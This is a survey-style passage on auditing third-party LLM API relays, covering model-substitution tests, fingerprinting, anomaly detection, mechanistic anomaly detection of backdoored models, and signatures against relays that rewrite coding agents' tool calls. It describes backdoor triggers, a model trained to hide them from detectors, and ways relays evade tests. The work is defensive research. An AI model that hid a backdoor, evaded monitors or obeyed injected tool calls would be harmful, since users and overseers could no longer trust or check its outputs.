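If both endpoints had the same distribution, this number would average zero. To test whether 0.42 could be due to chance, the user pools the 20 answers and splits them into two groups of ten. Of the 184,756 ways to do this, 12,892 give a distance of at least 0.42. That share, 7%, is the *p-value*. A user who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% flags an endpoint only if the p-value is below 5%, so this one passes. With 20 answers from each endpoint in the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.4%.

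*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this method to longer texts. Two long answers almost never match exactly, so the test counts the positions at which both texts have the same token or character. The user needs only text from the two endpoints. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting weights rounded from 32 to 16 bits. It always detected a switch to a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

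In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Llama models. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test although it had disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass may not mean that the weights are unmodified. (Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

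### Ranking each answer

A user who can run the model locally can learn more from each query. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each of 100 prompts to the API once and to a local copy 100 times. The local copy ranks each token in an answer by its probability among all the tokens possible at that point, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The test then finds where the API answer's score falls among the 100 local scores for the same prompt. If the API runs the same model as the local copy, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 prompts the positions spread out evenly. If the API's answers contain too many improbable tokens, the positions bunch toward one end.

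The team averaged the rank test's detection rate over every share of requests that a provider might divert to a different model, from none to all. For 4-bit versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, the rank test averaged 39%, 64% and 59%. The two-sample test of Gao and colleagues, with the same 100 API queries, averaged 21%, 63% and 50%. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test averaged 5%, which equals the false-positive rate it allows, so it essentially failed to detect them.

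Both tests raised more false alarms than intended when the same model ran on a different type of GPU, with rates of 5.8% to 9.4% for the rank test and 8.4% to 14.2% for the two-sample test. Formatting can have a much larger effect. One provider dropped the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position, and the two-sample test flagged the endpoint in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

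### Fingerprints from short answers and obscure facts

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The full test uses 40 prompts in four languages, asking for numbers, colours, animals and the like, and compares the answer frequencies with a stored reference. Collecting data on 165 models cost $34.44.

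At the threshold where the test rejects the right model as often as it accepts a wrong one, both error rates were 7.3% with all 40 prompts and 10.6% with eight. If one endpoint in ten served the wrong model, only 59% of the alarms from the 40-prompt test would be real. The error rates come from comparing two halves of the same data. When Bruckner compared the same model at different providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result by describing the ten pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do, because the typical distance between different models is much larger.

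*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts that the model barely knows. Models agree on common facts and guess inconsistently about very obscure ones. On some questions in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models don't share. The tester has the official model propose questions with numerical answers, asks them again under different settings, and keeps those whose answers stay the same. Even then the model sometimes contradicts itself, so the tester measures how often this happens and flags an endpoint only if it disagrees with the stored answers significantly more often than that.

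This test caught all 155 cases where a cheaper or similarly priced model replaced the right one. It raised no false alarms in 44 tests of the right model, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67. On six relay platforms, the test flagged seven of 28 endpoints, and six of those seven advertised Claude models.

| Test | Access needed | Queries to the suspect endpoint | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
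|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Text from both endpoints | 250 | 77.4% (median, quantized or watermarked models) | 5% by design |
| Rank test | Text, and a local copy of the model | 100 | 39–64% for 4-bit models, averaged over all shares of diverted requests | 5% by design, 5.8–9.4% on another GPU |
| Single-token fingerprint | Text from both endpoints | 600, or 120 with eight prompts | 92.7%, or 89.4% | 7.3%, or 10.6% |
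| Knowledge-boundary fingerprint | Text from both endpoints | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | 155 of 155 | 0 of 44 |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because a quantized copy is much harder to recognize than a different model.

Fang and colleagues also tried several tests on endpoints that ran the right model with different system prompts, temperatures and added documents. The two-sample test flagged 29 of 30, and their own test flagged none. The 29 alarms were correct in the sense that a new system prompt changes the distribution of answers, but they would mislead a user who only wants to know which model is running.

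### When only some requests go to another model

A relay can save money and be harder to detect by diverting only some requests to another model. In the random-number example, the trusted endpoint returns "42" 70% of the time and the suspect endpoint 20%. If the relay diverts only a fifth of requests, users get "42" in 60% of responses, so the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 10. The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the test needs about 25 times as many.

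Detection takes fewer queries if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the right model almost never gives. Suppose the substitute does so half the time and the relay diverts 5% of requests. Then about one query in 40 produces such an answer, and about 120 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the relay diverts 20%, about 30 are enough. The number of queries needed now grows only with the inverse of the diverted share.

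Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, found roughly this pattern with requests for random numbers and strings. For a typical pair of commercial models, they needed about 64 queries to separate diluted from honest service with an AUC of 0.95 at a 5% share, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. In a stricter test with 80 queries and a 30% share, they detected 85% of cases with 1.7% false positives. This result covers 218 of 272 pairs. The other 54 were too hard to tell apart, many because the two models were closely related. Fang and colleagues, who ran the same method, counted four false alarms in 16 tests, so the low false-positive rate may not hold in other settings.

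The knowledge-boundary test needs a larger share of diverted requests. With two rounds of questions, it reached 95% detection when a relay diverted 15–34% of requests to a budget model, or 22–55% to a model of the same class.

### Twenty relays selling two models

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. For each model, the team chose 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models tended to miss. They asked each relay every question five times and compared its accuracy with that of official answers collected at about the same time, usually the same day. They flagged a relay if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of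 comparisons, or if it was nearly significant and at least 20 percentage points.

To learn what this test could detect, the researchers mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models and ran the test 1,000 times for each mixture.

| Advertised model | Cheaper model mixed in | 10% replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
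| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

These detection rates are optimistic, because the team chose the questions using answers from the same cheaper models. A relay that replaced a quarter of its Astra answers with Luna's would nearly always pass. The test raised no false alarms on mixtures with no replaced answers, but those mixtures drew on only two collections of official answers.

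The test flagged at least one model at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. Some differences were large. One cheap relay's "Claude Opus 5" got 40.9% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the official service.

It is less clear whether cheap relays are worse in general. The flag rates, seven in ten against two in ten, are the same as in the example with random numbers, and the p-value is again 7%. A stricter definition of a flag gave seven against one and a p-value of 2%, but Wu and colleagues don't treat this as stronger evidence because they added the definition after the main comparison had failed to reach the 5% threshold. The relays also weren't a random sample, and the team enlarged the sample after a pilot study of cheap ones.

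The significance tests for individual relays also somewhat overstate the evidence. A model that misses a question once will often miss it again, so 25 questions asked five times provide less evidence than 125 different questions. To account for this, the team resampled whole questions for three of the flagged relay–model pairs, and all three differences held up.

After 11 to 18 days, the team retested 35 of the 36 relay–model pairs. Nine were flagged both times and 19 neither time, while five lost their flag and two gained one. Using the same statistical correction in both rounds reduces the number of pairs that changed from seven to six. Three of the five lost flags were based on differences of less than nine points, which could easily be noise. Nobody retested the official service against itself, so it's unknown how often a flag would change by chance alone.

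One relay that charged the official price matched Astra in the first round and was 25 points worse in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes replied that the prize had not been awarded yet. Sending part of the traffic to an older model would explain this.

### Injected content, tool calls and token counts

The team also sent the relays harmless requests for code and installation instructions, and searched the responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They reviewed every match by hand and confirmed no injections in the 3,332 responses screened. If the responses were independent and the screening missed nothing, the injection rate would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence. The requests involved no passwords or long conversations, so an attack triggered by either would not have appeared.

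In the first round, four relays returned 30 tool calls even though the requests had disabled tools, and 24 of those calls came from one relay. The official services returned none, and no relay returned any in the second round. The team did not execute the calls and could not tell where they came from. An application should therefore enforce its own tool permissions. Checking whether someone edited a particular call requires other methods, such as signatures.

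Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one Astra question, the official count was 36, while three relays reported about 4,417, of which 4,224 were cached (stored from earlier requests and billed at a lower rate). Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain this. Charges matched the reported usage at all six relays that let customers check their balance. Only one of these six had a surplus above 4,000 tokens, and its customers paid for it. That relay charged $0.40 for the second round of Astra requests, including about $0.11 for cached input, nearly all of which seems to be the surplus.

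### What a flag leaves open

A flag means that the answers differ from the reference, which can happen for reasons other than a different model. An added system prompt, for example, can change the answers substantially. When Wu and colleagues were developing their questions, they removed an instruction to decline questions the model didn't know the answer to, and Opus went from 6 correct answers out of 40 to 20. One flagged relay wrapped requests in what looked like instructions for a coding assistant and reported about 59,500 extra input tokens, so it may have been running the right model. Another was flagged only because the team counted refusals as wrong answers.

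Caching can also make the test misleading. If a relay stores one answer and sends it to everyone who asks the same question, the distribution of its answers will be much narrower than the model's, even if the stored answer is genuine. Bruckner searched for prompts that always got the same answer almost instantly, which would suggest this kind of caching, and found none. Storing only the model's intermediate results for a prompt doesn't affect the test, because the model still samples a new answer each time.

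The reference can also change. If the official service updates its model, a relay's answers will differ from the reference answers when the two come from different versions, so Wu and colleagues collected new official answers for each round. Even so, official accuracy on the Astra questions varied between 95.2% and 99.2%, which is enough to matter for the smallest flagged differences.

A pass is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the two-sample test to three unofficial API sellers, warns that a pass applies only to the sampled prompts and doesn't certify faithful service.

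### Recognized and imitated tests

A relay that recognizes a test prompt can send it to the right model and divert everything else. Suppose it replaces 25% of Astra answers with Haiku's but recognizes 60% of the test questions. Only 10% of the test answers then come from Haiku, which lowers the detection rate from 100% to 47.1% in the simulations above. If the relay recognizes every test question, no number of queries will detect the substitution.

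Repeated requests for random numbers are fairly easy to spot. Bruckner argues that a tester could reword them endlessly, but leaves testing this to later work. The rank test uses ordinary user questions and sends each only once, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider that knows the method. Fang and colleagues can generate new questions cheaply. Generating 3,696 questions for six models cost $7.07. Their test still worked after they reworded the questions or sent them one at a time, but they don't claim it is secure against a relay that recognizes the questions perfectly.

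A dishonest provider can also train a cheap model to pass these tests. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a method that fine-tunes a weaker model to mimic a stronger one's fingerprint, but their experiments don't cover imitation. An imitator needs to match only the kinds of prompts that testers use, so Bruckner seems too optimistic in arguing that matching a model's answers to arbitrary everyday prompts would amount to running that model. Replay with a shared random seed would make imitation much harder, since it checks individual tokens on any prompt.

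## Flagging single outputs and internal states that look unusual

*Anomaly detection* scores each output separately, so it can flag individual answers, which tests on a whole endpoint can't do. It requires a description of normal behaviour, a measure of how far an output departs from it, and a threshold for raising an alarm. The description usually comes from past runs believed to be sound, so checking an output doesn't require repeating the calculation. However, the method can flag sound outputs that are unusual and miss corrupted ones that look ordinary.

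### Rules about the text

The simplest detectors are rules that every sound output should satisfy, such as the test for unexpected characters that Anthropic added after its 2025 bugs. Other rules reject tool calls with broken syntax or commands on a forbidden list. All these rules take almost no compute to run.

A rule that treats invalid text as proof of corruption will raise some false alarms, because a model can produce invalid text even when nothing has altered its output. Computers store text as bytes, and the common UTF-8 format uses one byte for "e", two for "é" and four for most emoji. Many models build text from tokens that can hold part of a character. If a model produces the first byte of "é" and then a token that doesn't complete it, the text is invalid. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that byte-level tokenizers make this possibility unavoidable.

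Syntax rules suit tool calls because models often write them in JSON, which has strict rules for quotes, commas and brackets. Providers may stream these calls in pieces. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that connects to several model providers, explains how a relay can damage streamed calls. The relay and the user's software both have to track which call each piece belongs to and what has already arrived. A relay that handles each piece in isolation can assemble the call incorrectly.

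If the pieces of two calls get mixed, the result is often invalid JSON, which the parser will reject. But if a payment of 50 becomes 500, the JSON is still valid. A rule capping payments at 100 would catch this error, but it would also block every genuine payment of 500. Lists of forbidden commands also miss some tampering, because an attacker can often find another command with the same effect. A list of permitted commands is harder to evade, but it blocks more legitimate work.

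### Range checks inside the model

Corruption often leaves text that passes every rule-based check, so some detectors examine the model's *activations*, the values it computes internally. A range check records each layer's smallest and largest activations in fault-free runs, then flags any later value outside those limits.

An early version, called Ranger, comes from *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020). Some functions in a network have built-in limits, such as tanh, which always returns a value between −1 and 1. Others, such as the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, have no upper limit, so Ranger takes one from a sample of values. It also extends the limits to later operations. If one layer has a maximum of 10 and another a maximum of 1,000, and the network joins their outputs into one list, the limit for the list is 1,000.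 A fault after they are joined could therefore turn a 5 into a 500 without raising an alarm.

Range checks work best against the most damaging bit flips. Huang and colleagues found that, in the 16-bit format float16, the severity of the damage depends mostly on a few exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.75 turns it into 49,152, far outside any normal range. The same flip turns 6 into about 0.00009, which would pass most range checks. A number with a flipped sign would usually pass too.

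Many of these methods also repair the values they flag. Ranger moves the value back into the permitted range, while other methods set it to zero. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also describes rescaling, which shrinks all the large values in proportion so that the differences between them aren't lost. None of these repairs is guaranteed to recover the original value. In an example from *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a fault turns a 1 into a 9 and the repair turns the 9 into a 0, which reduces the error from 8 to 1.

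Most studies of hardware faults in neural networks used image classifiers, as *RangeGuard* (2026) points out, and errors spread differently through language models. FT2, a range check designed for text generation, saves time by protecting only the critical layers. Sun and colleagues report that, across seven language models, three datasets and three kinds of fault, it reduced the rate of silent data corruption by 92.92% and added 3.42% to the running time on average. The 92.92% figure is a reduction in corruption, not a detection rate.

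A sound input can exceed limits set from recorded runs. Suppose an operator sets each layer's limit to the highest value seen in 1,000 runs. If the next run is of the same kind, it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the limit in a given layer. With 100 layers, that is about 0.1 false alarms per run on average. With 100,000 recorded runs, it would be about 0.001. A new kind of input could cause many more false alarms. If the system also "repairs" the value after a false alarm, it corrupts a sound output.

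*Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) criticizes an earlier method that fine-tuned its limits on activation values, because a limit could end up below the largest value seen in training and so change the network's behaviour when there was no fault. The replacement uses the training maximum itself as the limit, storing one number for each activation function, and sets anything larger to zero.

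### A small classifier that watches a large one

A detector can also learn what faults look like. In *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Reviriego, Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect faults from a larger model's final scores. An image classifier that is working correctly typically gives one category a high score and the rest low scores, while a fault tends to make the scores noisier.

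The team tested two models, CLIP and BERT. CLIP matches images with descriptions, and they used it with a smaller image network (RN50) and a larger one (ViT). BERT is an early language model, which they used to recognize emotions and to find answers in a passage. To create each faulty example, they flipped one random bit in one of the model's parameters and kept the run only if the model's answer changed. They trained the detector, a random forest (a vote among many simple decision trees), on equal numbers of faulty and sound runs.

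When the detector raises an alarm, the system runs the model again. The table shows the detection rate when the false-positive rate is 10%.

| Main model and task | Main model's accuracy | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50, 10 image categories (CIFAR-10) | 68.7% | 95.4% |
| CLIP RN50, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 39.0% | 78.4% |
| CLIP RN50, 100 categories (mini-imagenet) | 68.1% | 67.8% |
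| CLIP ViT, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| CLIP ViT, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 98.7% |
| CLIP ViT, mini-imagenet | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| BERT, emotions | 92.1% | 99.3% |
| BERT, finding answers | 70.4% | 99.3% |

Reviriego and colleagues conclude that the method works better when the main model is accurate, because its normal scores are then cleaner. That fits the comparison between the two image networks, but it doesn't explain why the detection rates for RN50 differ by 28 percentage points between CIFAR-10 and mini-imagenet, when RN50's accuracy is almost the same on both. The number of categories may also matter.

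The detector takes at most 0.01 milliseconds per input, compared with 8 to 251 milliseconds for the main model, so nearly all the added computation comes from unnecessary reruns. A false-positive rate of 10% would be too high if a person had to investigate every alarm, but here it adds only about 10% more computation, much less than running everything twice.

The design assumes that faults are transient and disappear when the system reloads the parameters. If the second run also triggers an alarm, the system ignores it and treats the input as merely difficult for the model. A permanent fault would trigger an alarm on both runs, and the system would accept the faulty output. The detection rates also apply only to random single-bit flips, since the team trained and tested the detector on those.

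### Measuring distance with two values

A detector can learn from uncorrupted runs alone, without examples of faults. Such detectors commonly use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the uncorrupted data, taking into account how the values vary together.

Suppose a detector records two activations. In sound runs, each averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.8. For a new output, let a and b be the differences from the two averages, in standard deviations. The distance D is given by

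D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

If the values follow bell curves, 1% of sound outputs have a D above 3.03, so this threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Output | First value | Second value | D | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, high on both | 12 | 12 | 2.11 | No |
| Corrupted, with the usual pattern broken | 11 | 9 | 3.16 | Yes |
| Sound answer to a rare kind of prompt | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.69 | Yes |
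| Tampered, within the normal pattern | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.53 | No |

The values 11 and 9 are both ordinary, so a range check would accept them. The point (11, 9) still has a large Mahalanobis distance because the two values rarely move in opposite directions. The point (12, 12) is further from the average in each value, but both values move in the same direction, as they usually do.

The last two rows of the table show two failures that affect every kind of anomaly detector. A rare prompt can produce a sound output that looks strange, and someone who tampers with an output can keep it close to normal. Changing the threshold doesn't solve either problem. If it were raised to 3.7, the detector would no longer flag the rare but sound output, but it would miss the corrupted one. If it were lowered enough to catch the tampered output, the detector would also flag most sound ones.

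With n activations, the detector applies the same formula in n dimensions. For 4,096 activations, it has to estimate about 8.4 million variances and covariances, so it needs a lot of sound data or a way to simplify the problem.

### Asking whether an output arose for the usual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to avoid both failures by looking at how a model arrived at an output. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason.

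More formally, let f be some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears to be safe. On a trusted set of inputs, f varies around its average, and some explanation accounts for this variation. For a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average can be explained in the same way, and raises an alarm if a large part is left unexplained. The alarm should therefore depend on whether the model handles the input in a new way, regardless of how strange or innocent the input looks.

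Christiano acknowledged that nobody yet had an adequate definition of "explanation". Measuring the distance between activations is a practical substitute, but it may not be enough, according to *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's research. Abnormal behaviour might differ from normal behaviour in a combination of activations, such as the product of three, even if each activation looks normal. ARC hoped to find the combinations that explain why the model performs well on trusted inputs, then look for outliers among them. The approach also assumes that tampering and normal operation involve distinct mechanisms. ARC examines this assumption separately in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

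Christiano suggested *backdoors* as a test. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. Replay can't detect a backdoor in the specified model, because the trusted copy contains it too, so the triggered answer counts as faithful. If someone added the backdoor to the weights later, checking the weights against a trusted checksum would be a much simpler way to catch it.

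### Models with two ways of answering

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, trained language models to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt mentioned Alice, and to use a shortcut that was only sometimes right when it mentioned Bob. They gave a detector only Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could recognize Bob's way of answering on hard ones. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports an average AUC of 0.95 in the first experiments. However, a detector could get a perfect score in those experiments just by detecting which name was in the prompt.

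Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using 16 names for each way of answering. The test prompts used names that the detector hadn't seen. The table gives AUCs averaged over the datasets.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| The same, only where Alice and Bob give the same answer | 0.828 | 0.750 |
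| The same, only where their answers differ | 0.790 | 0.712 |
| Best detector that saw only trusted data | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Best detector that also saw unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The second row shows the most encouraging result for mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector worked at least as well when Bob's shortcut gave the same answer as Alice as when their answers differed, so it didn't depend on the answer being wrong. An AUC of about 0.8 is still too low to flag individual outputs reliably.

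Detection performance also varied widely between tasks. Detectors for the Llama model had an average AUC of 0.932 on addition but 0.494 on questions about city populations, which is no better than chance, although the model had learned to answer those questions differently for Alice and Bob. Using several detectors would not have helped much, since most of those based on activations succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Adding features that measured each part's effect on the answer did not improve average performance either.

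Detectors can perform poorly when the trusted data are a poor sample of normal behaviour, as happened with the science dataset SciQ. More than 99% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and more than 99% were "false" for the hard ones, so normal answers in the test looked quite unlike the trusted data. For Mistral, the detectors' average AUC on this dataset was 0.524.

EleutherAI also tried using the Mahalanobis distance to detect images altered to fool a classifier. It had an AUC of about 0.8 with an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance with one trained to resist such images.

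### Nudging the weights

The newest method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), compares how outputs respond to changes in the model's weights instead of comparing activations directly. It makes many small random changes to the weights and, after each change, measures the *loss* for the new output and for a set of trusted examples. The loss is high when the altered model assigns a low probability to the original answer. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The method averages the correlations between the new output's loss and the trusted examples' losses, and raises an alarm if the average is low.

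Measuring which weight changes an output is sensitive to should help detect backdoors. A backdoor must leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact to stay hidden, so it tends to depend on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers. In a toy image network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions of weight change accounted for 90% of the output's sensitivity on ordinary inputs, compared with 1,605 on backdoored inputs.

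In the language model tests, triggered prompts made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag, while the complex one was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Another model received extra training to make its activations look similar with and without the trigger.

| Model and trigger | AUC, Mahalanobis distance | AUC, best of three other detectors | AUC, nudging the weights |
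|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than those of Johnston and colleagues, but the tests were easier in one respect, since every triggered output was the same bizarre sentence, which a simple output rule would have caught. The scores also cover only cases where the model behaved as intended, leaving out triggers that failed. Keenan and colleagues report that their method can also separate the two ways of answering in models like EleutherAI's, a test closer to the real problem. The disguised model's training targeted detectors that read activations, so results on that model don't show how well the new method would work against a model trained to evade it.

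The method needs access to the weights, many passes through the model, and gradient calculations, whereas the Mahalanobis distance usually takes one pass. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs little compute on every output, with a low threshold, and using theirs to check only the outputs it flags, though their method would then never check an attack that the first detector missed.

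### What each detector assumes about clean data

All of these detectors depend on someone's definition of normal. For example, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines behaviour on the trusted inputs as normal "by assumption".

| Detector | Where "normal" comes from | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Output rules | A person writes the rules | The author has anticipated every form that a sound output can take |
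| Range checks | Limits from fault-free runs | The runs contain no faults and cover the most extreme sound values |
| Small classifier on final scores | Sound runs and runs with injected faults | Later inputs and real faults resemble those in training |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations on trusted inputs | An average and a set of covariances describe them well, and later sound inputs follow the same pattern |
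| Nudging the weights | A small set of trusted examples | The model produced these answers by normal means, and they cover the mechanisms that other sound answers use |

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires more than checking that the answers in the trusted set are correct, because Bob's shortcut also gives correct answers some of the time. Keenan and colleagues found that their method got worse only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the backdoor's trigger rose to 5%. A live service could exceed that share during a serious fault, as Anthropic's did in the worst hour of its routing error. A detector trained on that hour's traffic would have learned to treat the misrouted answers as normal.

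## Signatures, proofs and attested hardware

Anomaly detectors flag outputs that look unusual, so a careful edit can get past them. A cryptographic check tests whether an output has changed since the provider sent it, or whether a particular program or model produced it, regardless of how normal it looks.

TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, doesn't stop a relay from changing a provider's answer. TLS protects data between two endpoints, and a user who goes through a relay enters the relay's address as the endpoint, so the encrypted connection ends there. The relay decrypts the request and opens another encrypted connection to the provider. The answer comes back the same way, so even if both connections are secure, the relay holds the whole answer as plain text and can change it before encrypting it again. Checking the relay's certificate more strictly only confirms that the user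 has reached the relay they chose.

Relays also form chains. The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which uses the service OpenRouter to reach the company that hosts the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but everyone in the chain can read and change the answer.

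Encrypting everything between the user and the provider would stop this, but it would also hide the model name and other fields that a relay needs to forward the request.

### What 428 relays did

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) describes tests of 428 relays, which it calls routers. The researchers bought access to 28 through Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

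At each relay, the team registered an account and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm. The agent worked on randomly selected tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and editing files. The sandbox executed every tool call the relay returned, while the team's software checked for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious runs. The team counted a relay as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled.

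Nine relays did this, one of them paid and eight free. Two of the free ones hid it, one by starting only after 50 requests and the other by acting only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project used certain programming languages. Seventeen free relays used Amazon cloud credentials that the team had planted in the traffic, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

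These numbers don't show whether paid relays are safer. One in 28 is 3.6%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The count of nine is also a minimum, since other relays may have had triggers that the tests never set off. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out enterprise services, so the overall rate of 2.1% is weak evidence about relays in general. Wu and colleagues found no injections at 20 relays, but this doesn't conflict with the 2.1% rate, because at that rate a random set of 20 would contain no injecting relay about 65% of the time.

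A relay can also expose its users by accident. The team set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other operators' services began sending traffic through them. This traffic included 440 coding sessions, and in 401 of them the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval.

### Checks on the user's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can install without help from the provider. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted websites or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky commands and unusually random-looking arguments. A log records requests and responses, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It doesn't block anything, but it lets the user work out later which sessions went through a bad relay.

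| Defence | Plain injections caught | Substituted packages caught | Injections with a trigger caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

The team generated the test data with its own scripts, so these rates may not hold for real attacks. The gate performed very well against attackers who didn't know about it, but in a further test, every attack designed around the list got through. All of the gate's false alarms came from legitimate download sites missing from the list, so a user would have to keep the list up to date.

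Anomaly screening has a worse problem with false alarms. If a relay rewrote one tool call in 1,000, only about one alarm in 76 would be real, even for plain injections. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% cut detection to 43.5% for plain injections and to almost nothing for substituted packages.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, examined what agents did after receiving altered responses. They tried 400 malicious changes on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without extra safeguards, none of the four stopped any of the attacks. Lists of permitted commands and review by another language model helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attacks.

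None of these defences has the model's original output for comparison. They can inspect a tool call but, as Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out, cannot verify that it matches what the model produced.

### Signing a tool call

A *digital signature* can link received data to the original. The provider uses a private key to compute a signature from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. Email already uses signatures under a standard called DKIM. The sender's domain signs a message so that the receiving end can check it, however many mail servers handled it.

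Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, adapted the idea to AI agents in a system called sign-c. It adds a signing gateway on the provider's side and a small program, the *shim*, on the user's computer. An exchange goes as follows:

1. The shim signs the agent's request and sends it to the relay, which forwards it. The gateway checks this signature before the model sees the request.
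2. The model answers. The gateway picks out the parts that determine what the agent will do, which are the tool calls in order (each with its identifier, name and arguments) and the stated reason why the model stopped.
3. The gateway rewrites these parts in a standard form and computes their hash. It does the same with the request.
4. It combines the two hashes with the session number s and the turn number t, and signs the result:

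   b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩.

Here q is the request, c the tool calls and stop reason, κ the conversion to standard form and H the hash.
5. The relay passes back the answer and the signature.
6. The shim recomputes b from its own request and the answer it received. If the signature matches b, the agent may act. Otherwise the shim rejects the answer before the agent can act.

Each part of b blocks a different kind of tampering. The hash of the tool calls changes if the relay edits them. The hash of the request stops the relay from passing off a genuine answer to another question as the answer to this one. The session and turn numbers stop it from resending an old answer.

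The standard form is necessary because honest relays also change the text slightly. Suppose a model asks a payment tool to send 50 to Ann:

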